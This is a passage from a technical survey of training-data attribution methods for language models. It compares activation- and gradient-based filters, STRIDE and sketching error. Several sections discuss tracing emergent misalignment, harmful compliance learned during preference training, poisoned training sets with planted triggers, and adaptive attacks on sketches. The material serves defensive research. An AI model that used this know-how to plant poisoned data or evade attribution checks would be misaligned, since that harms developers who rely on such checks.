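The filter and the difference can rank examples differently. If a training answer scores 3.0 along v and the model's own answer scores 2.8, the filter gives 3.0 and the difference gives 0.2. For a second example with scores of 1 and −1, the filter gives 1 and the difference gives 2. The model would probably learn more from the second example, but the filter ranks it lower. Neither version has an error bound, and replacing the second matrix with the identity assumes that the training text and the test prompt affect the activations in the same simple way.

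Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets, each an even mix of harmless examples and harmful ones, such as bad medical advice, insecure code or wrong answers to maths problems. They then scored the examples, removed those with the highest or lowest scores, and retrained. On every dataset, filtering with Concept Influence changed the traits more than filtering with ordinary influence functions. The versions that need less computation were competitive when the training data resembled the test prompts. On the maths mistakes, the vector filter sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples.

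| Method | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 s |
| Projection difference | 142 s |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 s |
| Ordinary influence function | 1,161 s |

The last two times exclude the computation of the inverse curvature.

The vector filter did best on OpenAssistant, a real collection of conversations of which 2–3% are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its malice score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that the filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and a malice score of 0.8. The malice scores are all close to zero, so the improvement is small in absolute terms.

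### Matching differences between activations

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) traces a harmful behaviour that nobody had deliberately introduced. It studies OLMo 2 7B before and after preference training, which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt to teach the model to favour the accepted answer over the rejected one. The model refused certain harmful requests before this stage, but afterwards it complied if the request also included an instruction about length or format.

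They represented both the behaviour and the training data as differences between activations:

1. For each of 150 prompts that showed the behaviour, they ran the earlier model on the later model's answer and on its own, averaged the activations over each answer's tokens, and subtracted the second average from the first. The mean over all 150 prompts is the behaviour vector.
2. For each training pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's average activation from the accepted answer's.
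3. They ranked the pairs by cosine similarity to the behaviour vector.

Subtraction removes any component that both answers share, so this method needs no separate centring step. It needs only one vector of 4,096 numbers per training pair. The vectors for all 378,000 pairs take up about 3 GB, which an analyst could store without a sketch.

Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs and repeating the preference training reduced harmful responses by 63% on 120 separate prompts. In many of these pairs, a harmful answer was labelled as accepted and a refusal as rejected. Swapping the labels instead of removing the pairs reduced harmful responses by 78%, but slightly lowered performance in mathematics. Twenty language models had written the answers, and removing every pair with an answer from the four most suspect models reduced harmful responses by 84%. If all 20 had contributed equally, this would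 have removed over a third of the data, compared with 8% in the first experiment.

The activation method did better than two alternatives when the researchers removed 30,000 pairs, but worse than both when they removed the smallest number of pairs. One alternative was a language model that rated toxicity. The other compared gradients after a random projection to 8,192 dimensions, using adapters trained on 5% of the data. Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30 with activations, $320 with gradients and $500 with the language model. These figures exclude the search for the 150 prompts, in which Goodfire generated and rated about 3.2 million answers. The activation and gradient methods both used these prompts, but the toxicity rating did not need them.

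Keeping the full difference vectors also lets an analyst look for behaviours nobody has named yet. Xiao and Aranguri compared random user prompts with random training pairs and clustered the similarities. Some clusters reflected formatting or longer greetings, and two contained harmful requests that only the later model answered. The training pairs encouraged compliance in one of these two clusters but refusal in the other, where the model had learned the opposite of what the pairs were meant to teach. A sketch would be useful for this kind of open-ended search over a much larger dataset because the relevant directions are unknown.

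### Recovering influence from subsets with STRIDE

*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effects of subsets of the training data and uses these estimates to work out which examples matter. The idea comes from compressed sensing, a method for recovering a long vector with few non-zero entries from a small number of weighted sums of its entries.

Suppose there are six training examples and four subsets, and each example belongs to a different pair of subsets. The analyst measures how each subset affects a query and gets 0, 3, 0 and 3. With four equations and six unknowns, many sets of influences fit the measurements. The sparsest explanation is that the one example in both the second and fourth subsets has an influence of 3 and the rest have none. STRIDE finds such explanations by minimising the squared error plus a penalty on the sum of the absolute influences.

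The measurements are a sketch of the query's influence vector, which has one entry per training example. If at most s of the n examples matter, the number of subsets needed is proportional to s log(n/s). For the largest experiment, where n was 11.4 million, setting s = 50 gives 617 subsets, before multiplying by an unknown constant. Dagli and colleagues used 1,000. The guarantee assumes exact measurements and perfectly additive influences, and neither assumption holds for STRIDE.

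Retraining a model for each subset would take too much compute, so STRIDE trains a small steering operator for each one. The operator reads an activation from the frozen model and adjusts the scores of the possible next tokens. Its training objectives are to improve predictions on the subset's examples, leave other predictions unchanged, and make the effects of different examples add up. STRIDE then measures how much the loss on a query drops when the operator is switched on. The training procedure uses no retrained models, although the paper's introduction describes the operators as fitted to real retraining results. The measurements therefore show how an adjustment that suits the subset affects the query, which may differ from the effect of training on that subset.

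Dagli and colleagues used retraining to evaluate the method. They computed the linear datamodeling score (LDS) for pretrained models of four sizes, with 256 subsets and 500 queries. AirRep, the closest competitor, is a text encoder trained to predict influence.

| Method | 286M | 537M | 897M | 1.38B | Hours, 1.38B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | 0.158 | 0.179 | 0.160 | 0.167 | 9.9 |
| AirRep | 0.141 | 0.159 | 0.144 | – | 116.1 |
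| LoGra | 0.113 | 0.127 | 0.114 | 0.114 | 52.3 |
| GTE text embeddings | 0.101 | 0.113 | 0.103 | 0.128 | 3.0 |
| Keyword statistics | 0.084 | 0.095 | 0.086 | 0.089 | 8.3 |
| Representation similarity | 0.069 | 0.075 | 0.070 | 0.074 | 24.1 |

The times for AirRep and LoGra are extrapolations from partial runs. Training the operators took about nine of STRIDE's ten hours, and the trained operators can be reused for new queries. All the scores are low, and STRIDE's varied widely between queries. The third training objective may also favour STRIDE on this test, since the LDS treats influences as additive.

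Plain representation similarity did worst, as it had on GPT-2 in the LoRIF tests. STRIDE's advantage over it suggests that activations contain more information about influence than their similarity captures. STRIDE had a higher LDS than AirRep on two of the four fine-tuning datasets and a lower LDS on the other two.

Two practical tests were less decisive. When each method chose 1,000 examples for each of 66 language tasks, STRIDE's choices led to an average score of 49.7, compared with 43.0 for random examples and 49.5 for keyword statistics. In the other test, the researchers planted benchmark problems in a small model's training data. LoGra found 62% of the planted copies, and LoGra and STRIDE together found 74%. Adding a second method's results cannot lower this figure, so the increase shows that the two methods find partly different examples, but not that STRIDE is more accurate.

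### Recognising harmful data and predicting its effect

Most of these tests use data in which some examples are obviously harmful, so a method can do well by recognising harmful text. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi et al., 2026) separated recognition from influence by fine-tuning OLMo 3 7B on career advice that was all bad. The model then gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing the 20% of examples with the highest EK-FAC scores lowered this to 40%, and removing the lowest-scoring 20% raised it to almost 55%. Removing the examples that a safety classifier rated most harmful made no significant difference. Each result is an average over 12 training runs.

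In a mixture of good and bad advice, the classifier identified the bad examples with an AUC of 0.9998, where 1 means that every bad example ranks above every good one. EK-FAC's AUC was only 0.917, but filtering with it worked at least as well as filtering with the classifier. Paulo and colleagues also tried the cosine similarity of gradients randomly projected to 256 dimensions per module, without inverse curvature, and it did nearly as well as EK-FAC. They did not test a method based on activations, but the vector filter could have the same weakness as the classifier, since it scores the content of a text without accounting for what the model already does.

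Narrow fine-tuning may also make activation methods look better than they are. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that the subject of such training was still detectable when the fine-tuned chat model was compared with the original base model, even though that difference also includes everything the model learned in chat training. Ordinary training on varied data may not leave such a clear direction to search for.

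Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, compared several methods on both kinds of data. They first mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. For each method, they then removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest and retrained the model on the rest.

| Method | Share of risky examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
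| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| Random removal | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Activation differences | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 97% | 0% |

Here the activation methods did much better than EK-FAC. Rosser and Lee also studied seven behaviours that OLMo 3 7B shows after ordinary fine-tuning, such as using bold text, presenting both sides of an argument and telling users that their feelings are valid. They fine-tuned the model on about 25,000 varied examples, removed the 10% or 25% that each method ranked highest, and retrained. For nearly every behaviour, no method did reliably better than random removal. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained phrases like "your feelings are valid", yet removing 10% of the data did not make the model use such phrases less often.

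Refusal was the exception, and probes and the language-model judge could both find the examples responsible for it. This fits Xiao and Aranguri's success, since they traced a failure to refuse.

Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned most of the other behaviours as part of a general assistant character, which almost any fine-tuning data could bring out. Training only on coding problems also produced most of them, which supports this explanation. If so, thousands of interchangeable examples each contribute a little, and an analyst could not remove the behaviour by deleting a small set of them, even with a perfect ranking. STRIDE's sparse regression would also be unreliable for such behaviours, because it assumes that only a few examples matter.

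## When sketch error changes the conclusion

Sketch error can easily hide an influence spread thinly over thousands of examples, and such an influence is also hard to remove by deleting data. Most analysts read only the top ten or twenty examples out of perhaps a million. A sketch can be accurate for nearly every example and still fill that list with unrelated text, because sorting by score brings the largest errors to the top.

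### The largest chance score

Suppose an analyst compares a query gradient with a million training gradients, all of length 1, by inner product with no curvature matrix. According to *Sign-Full Random Projections* (2018), the inner product after a Gaussian projection to k dimensions has variance (1 + ρ²)/k, where ρ is its true value. When ρ is small, the typical error is about 1/√k, or about 0.016 at k = 4,096. The errors are close to normally distributed, and *Foundations of Vector Retrieval* (2024) shows that random-sign projections behave the same way.

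If all the training gradients are at right angles to the query, their scores scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.016. The largest of a million normal draws is usually about 4.8 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-scoring unrelated example gets about 0.075. An additional example with a true similarity of 0.05 would typically rank around 700th, because about 690 unrelated examples would score above 0.05 by chance. It would reach the top ten about 14% of the time and first place about 5% of the time.

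The table gives the typical largest chance score for other values of k and other corpus sizes.

| k | 10,000 examples | 1 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.119 | 0.151 | 0.189 |
| 4,096 | 0.060 | 0.075 | 0.095 |
| 16,384 | 0.030 | 0.038 | 0.047 |
| 65,536 | 0.015 | 0.019 | 0.024 |

Quadrupling k halves this threshold, while increasing the number of examples from a million to a billion raises it by only a quarter. At k = 16,384, the example with a similarity of 0.05 would rank first among a million examples more than 90% of the time.

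An error bound for a single pair of vectors doesn't guarantee that the top of a ranked list is correct. *Node Similarities under Random Projections* (2024) shows that k = 6,400 dimensions are enough to keep one cosine similarity within 0.05 of its true value, ρ, with at least 95% probability. But at that k, the largest score arising by chance among a million examples is still 0.06. The paper also shows that dividing the dot product of two sketches by their lengths reduces the variance to (1 − ρ²)²/k. At k = 4,096, this cuts the typical error from 0.021 to 0.003 when the true similarity is 0.9, but makes almost no difference when it is 0.05.

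Statisticians call the same effect spurious correlation. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) shows that the largest sample correlation between one variable and many unrelated ones grows with the number of variables, and warns that this leads to false discoveries.

A list of chance matches can also look meaningful. Near-copies of a text have nearly the same gradient, so they have nearly the same sketch and error. If one version of an unrelated web page gets a high score by chance, the other versions will too, and the analyst may mistake ten similar pages for a pattern.

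An inverse curvature matrix changes these figures, and leakage or light damping can make the errors larger.

### Why groups are easier to measure

Sketching is linear, so adding the sketches of several examples gives the sketch of their summed gradient. The error in the group's score is roughly proportional to the length of the summed gradient. If the individual gradients are nearly orthogonal, that length grows only with the square root of the number of examples. If the examples also share a weak effect on the query, the true score grows in proportion to the number of examples.

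Suppose each example in a group has a true similarity of 0.01 to the query, and the gradients are otherwise unrelated. At k = 4,096, the group scores are as follows.

| Examples in the group | True score | Typical error | Score divided by error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.016 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.16 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 2.7 | 37 |

A hundred examples together stand out clearly from the noise, although no single example does. The gain slows in the last row because the shared part makes up a large portion of the summed vector. Groups of near-copies gain nothing because the length of their summed vector grows as fast as their true score. The method works best for questions such as whether one website or type of document influenced a behaviour.

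The analyst has to choose the group without looking at the sketched scores, because the highest scores tend to have positive errors, which add up instead of cancelling. Among a million unrelated examples, the 1,000 with the highest sketched scores average 0.053 by chance, so their scores sum to 53, although the true sum is zero. A group of 1,000 chosen in advance would have a typical error of 0.5.

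### Rankings that changed with k or the sample

Tong and colleagues measured how projection changes a ranking of training images when the true ranking is known. They trained a linear classifier with 1,800 parameters on CIFAR-10 and sampled 100 training images and 100 test images. They found the true effect of each training image by retraining without it, then compared the resulting rankings with TRAK's. The table shows how many test images had the same top-ranked training image in both rankings, and what share of the true top 10 and top 50 TRAK recovered.

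| | Same top image | Top 10 recovered | Top 50 recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No projection | 75 | 77.2% | 80.5% |
| k = 1,350 | 68 | 57.6% | 67.4% |
| k = 900 | 44 | 47.3% | 62.8% |
| k = 450 | 26 | 34.3% | 58.6% |

A random ranking of the 100 candidates would recover 10% of the top 10 and 50% of the top 50, so at k = 450 the choice of the top half is only slightly better than chance. The top image is wrong for 74 test images at k = 450, compared with 32 at k = 1,350. Even without projection, a quarter of the top images are wrong because the formula itself is approximate.

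These figures come from one small model, without damping or error bars. The percentages don't carry over to large networks, where k is a much smaller fraction of p. But the results do show that projection can change which example an analyst would name as the main cause.

Attribution papers rarely report how much a top-ten list changes when only the random projection changes. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports a related test in which the seed determined the evaluation prompts. It fits a weight for each of 75 features on each sample of 2,000 prompts. The weight vectors from different samples had cosine similarities of about 0.8, but any two samples shared only two to four of their top five features.

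The difference in influence scores between examples with different labels was even less stable. It ranged from −1.04 to 0.20 standard deviations, so its sign depended on the sample. The overall direction is more stable than the order of the top few features because it combines information from all 75. The paper recommends larger evaluation sets for influence attribution.

### Why examples with very large gradients dominate

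The calculations above assume gradients of equal length, but lengths vary, and longer gradients produce larger sketching errors. Suppose 1,000 of the million unrelated examples have gradients of length 10. At k = 4,096, their scores have a standard deviation of 0.16, and about 300 of them will score above 0.075, the largest chance score among the ordinary examples, so they will make up almost all of the top of the list.

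The influence formula itself also becomes less accurate for gradients with large norms, so removing the sketch doesn't solve the problem. *Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data* (2024) compared predicted parameter changes with retraining for 100 MNIST examples and found that the error grew linearly with the gradient norm. In its experiments on tracing leaked private data, examples containing tokens with large gradients always received the highest scores. Retraining without some of these examples barely changed the parameters, and sometimes did not change them at all.

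Some long gradients do belong to influential examples. *RelatIF* (2020) explains that an outlier can move the parameters so far that it affects many different queries. In its illustration, one outlier ranks first for two test examples, even though other training examples point more closely in each query's direction. A high score may therefore be correct but do little to explain why the model gave a particular output.

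Normalising, which divides each gradient by its length, removes the advantage of long gradients but changes what the score measures. Suppose the query gradient has length 1, example A's gradient has length 10 and a cosine similarity of 0.1 with the query, and example B's has length 1 and a similarity of 0.6. Their inner products with the query are 1.0 and 0.6, so A ranks first. After normalising, the scores are 0.1 and 0.6, so B ranks first. A is the better answer if the analyst wants to know which example to delete to change the output most, while B is better if the analyst wants an example that affects this output more than it affects the model in general.

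Chang and colleagues point out that the unit-length scaling in TrackStar corresponds to a version of RelatIF's score, which ranks examples by how much they would change the query's loss for a fixed change in the overall loss. Simply adding normalised scores can't predict the effect of removing a group of examples, because normalising discards how far each example moves the parameters.

Leaving out gradient length can also help find influential examples that the model predicts confidently. Their gradients are small, so ordinary influence scores can miss them even if they mattered earlier in training. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) tested normalised scores on poisoned training sets, in which an attacker has planted examples to change the model's behaviour. Dividing by the length of the full gradient worked best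 for poisoned text, while dividing only by the size of the loss function's own derivative worked better in another set of experiments.

*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) stresses that gradient size has a large effect on training, so an analyst should look at both the normalised and unnormalised scores. If an example ranks first only before normalising, the analyst should check whether it also ranks first for unrelated queries. Schioppa and colleagues found that the two rankings differed on MNIST with some wrong labels. For an image of a 5, the normalised ranking put 5s in a similar style at the top, while the unnormalised ranking could also include a different digit mislabelled as a 5.

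### Queries built from earlier answers

The guarantees for random projections and count sketches assume nobody chooses the vectors with knowledge of the random matrix. Each score reveals some information about the matrix, because its error depends on the matrix. Someone who collects enough scores can use them to construct a vector for which the sketch fails.

Cohen, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of CountSketch to Adaptive Inputs*, showed how to do this for a count sketch with several independent rows of buckets. To estimate one coordinate, the program takes the median of its signed bucket values across the rows. It then reports a fixed number of the coordinates with the largest estimates. The attack has four steps:

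1. Build many vectors in which coordinates 1 and 2 are equally large. Add enough even larger coordinates that the program has room to report only one of the two.
2. Add fresh random noise to each vector, spread over coordinates that no other vector uses.
3. Keep the noise from every vector for which the program left out coordinate 1. On average, this noise lowers the estimate for coordinate 1.
4. Add up the saved noise and put it in a final vector in which coordinate 1 is by far the largest.

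The small errors add up in the same direction, so the program fails to report coordinate 1 in the final vector. The number of queries needed is proportional to the number of rows. In simulations with 100 rows, the accumulated error equaled the ordinary noise after about 500 queries and reached four times the noise after about 8,000.

Changing the estimator helps only up to a point. *Tricking the Hashing Trick* (Cohen, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that works against any correct estimator, including one for inner products. Using a number of queries proportional to the square of the number of rows, the attack produces a vector of pure noise that appears from its sketch to have a large coordinate. Vectors with very few non-zero entries are safe because the program can recover them exactly.

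Dense projections are vulnerable too. The survey *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (2026) presents a 2013 result by Hardt and Woodruff that a polynomial number of adaptive queries defeats any linear sketch. *No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier* (Cohen and Stemmer, 2026) lowers this number to about k², ignoring a logarithmic factor, for sketches that estimate a vector's length. With probability at least 0.9, the attack ends in a batch of queries in which close to half the answers are substantially wrong. It works even if the program answering the queries was written with knowledge of the attack and changes its method after every query.

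At k = 4,096, k² is about 17 million. If the user needs errors as small as 1/√k, a number of queries proportional to k is enough. The theorem is about lengths, so it doesn't directly give the number of queries that would corrupt a ranking. GraSS and RISE also use a single row of buckets without a median, so the query counts for count sketches don't apply to them directly.

Most attribution work differs from these attacks because the developer computes the training gradients before drawing the projection, and the analyst writes queries about behaviour without knowing the projection's errors. Reading the results and writing a new prompt on the same topic is also fairly safe, because the new gradient depends mainly on the prompt and the model. Trying 50 unrelated prompts creates more chances for a false match, but at k = 4,096 it raises the largest score expected by chance in a corpus of a million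 examples only from 0.075 to 0.087.

The risk is much greater when a program builds new vectors directly from the scores. For example, an analyst might average the gradients of the 1,000 best matches and use the result as a "concept" in a second search. If all the matches are unrelated to the query, the averaged gradient's true cosine similarity to the query is zero, but the estimate from the same sketch at k = 4,096 is about 0.86. A single round of selection can produce this error because the first search returned a million scores, all computed with the same projection. The same problem can arise when software repeatedly adjusts a prompt or steering vector to raise a sketched score, or when someone designing poisoned data can see the scores.

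Cohen, Lyu and colleagues argue that parts of their attack can occur in routine use, because systems often combine inputs that received the same label. They also propose adding random noise to the answers as a defence, so that each answer reveals less about the hashes. In attribution, it is usually simpler to choose examples with one projection and score the combined vector with an independent projection or with full gradients.

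### Checks and what they miss

The easiest check is to repeat the search with a new random projection. An unrelated example has almost no chance of ranking in the top ten of a million in two independent projections, so examples that appear in both lists probably have a real similarity to the query. But failing to appear in both is only weak evidence that an example is unrelated. At k = 4,096, the example with a true similarity of 0.05 would appear in both lists only about 2% of the time.

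With a dense projection, getting two separate sketches doesn't require a second pass over the data. The rows of the projection are independent, so the first 2,048 numbers of a 4,096-number sketch and the last 2,048 are each a sketch after rescaling. A count sketch needs a second set of hashes, because it puts each coordinate into only one bucket.

A correlation over all examples can hide changes at the top of the lists, so analysts should compare the top separately. Wojnowicz and colleagues found almost perfect agreement between two projections, but 0.1% of their files accounted for 6.3% of the total influence. A few very large scores can keep such a correlation high even if the order of the other files changes.

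Agreement between seeds shows only that the sketch has little random variation. Both runs use the same gradients, curvature, damping and influence formula, so any error in these affects both lists equally. Wojnowicz and colleagues left the penalty out of their formula, and repeating the analysis with new projections would not have revealed any distortion this caused. Some errors from the projection itself are also the same for every seed. For example, undamped self-influence shrinks when k is below the rank of F.

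Retraining the model with a new seed tests a different source of variation. *f-INE* (2025) treats influence as varying between training runs and measures how much each example's score changes across three of them. Over the full dataset, its scores varied 64% less than those from LESS, an earlier gradient-based method. Low variation helps an analyst who wants to know a dataset's usual effect, but an analyst investigating a particular model also needs scores that reflect that model's training run.

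Recomputing exact scores for a shortlist removes false matches caused by the sketch, but it can't recover a real match that the sketch left off the shortlist. At k = 4,096, the example with a similarity of 0.05 has a 54% chance of making a shortlist of 1,000 from a million examples, 81% for a shortlist of 10,000 and 97% for one of 100,000. A shortlist of 10,000 requires full gradients for only 1% of the corpus. The recomputed scores are exact only for the chosen formula, so if that formula is EK-FAC, they still contain EK-FAC's errors.

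An analyst can measure how many matches a sketch misses by inserting vectors with known similarities to the query's gradient. To make a vector with a similarity of 0.05, the analyst multiplies the query's unit-length gradient by 0.05 and adds a random vector at right angles to it, scaled so that the sum has length 1. The result is then sketched and added to the index. If the index contains 100 of these vectors and a million unrelated ones, about 54 of the 100 should reach the top 1,000 at k = 4,096. A much lower number would point to a problem with the software or the sketch. The test takes very little compute, but it doesn't check whether gradient similarity predicts influence.

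To test that, the developer has to plant real examples before training. They could add invented facts to the data in different numbers of copies, train the model, confirm that it learned them, and count how many planted texts the method finds. Comparing the model with one trained without the planted texts shows what they changed. Planted texts are often more distinctive than ordinary ones, as with the "howdy!" trigger in the RISE tests, so a method that finds them may still miss the weak influences that ordinary text has on each query.

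People can confirm some conclusions by inspecting the data, without any influence formula. Wojnowicz and colleagues examined the ten most influential files that their model classified as malicious but the labelling software had labelled harmless. Eight turned out to be malicious or suspicious, including a video editor infected with a worm. This is good evidence that the ranking was useful for finding wrong labels, but it doesn't measure how much each file affected the model.

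Retraining without the top-ranked examples tests the sketch and the formula together, so it can't show which one caused a failure. It also works poorly for a short list. When Wojnowicz and colleagues removed the 23 highest-ranked files out of 2.3 million, the total change in the regression weights was 4,646, compared with 4,486 for 23 random files. Both changes were probably mostly noise from refitting the model. Removing the 230,000 highest-ranked files changed the weights by 79,026, compared with 17,049 for the same number of random files.

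Even if removing many examples at once has the predicted effect, the order of individual examples may still be wrong. To check a few examples, the analyst has to retrain several times with and without them and compare the difference with the variation between seeds. Removing random examples whose gradients are as long as those of the tested examples would be a better control than removing any random examples, because it would show whether the scores contain more information than gradient length.
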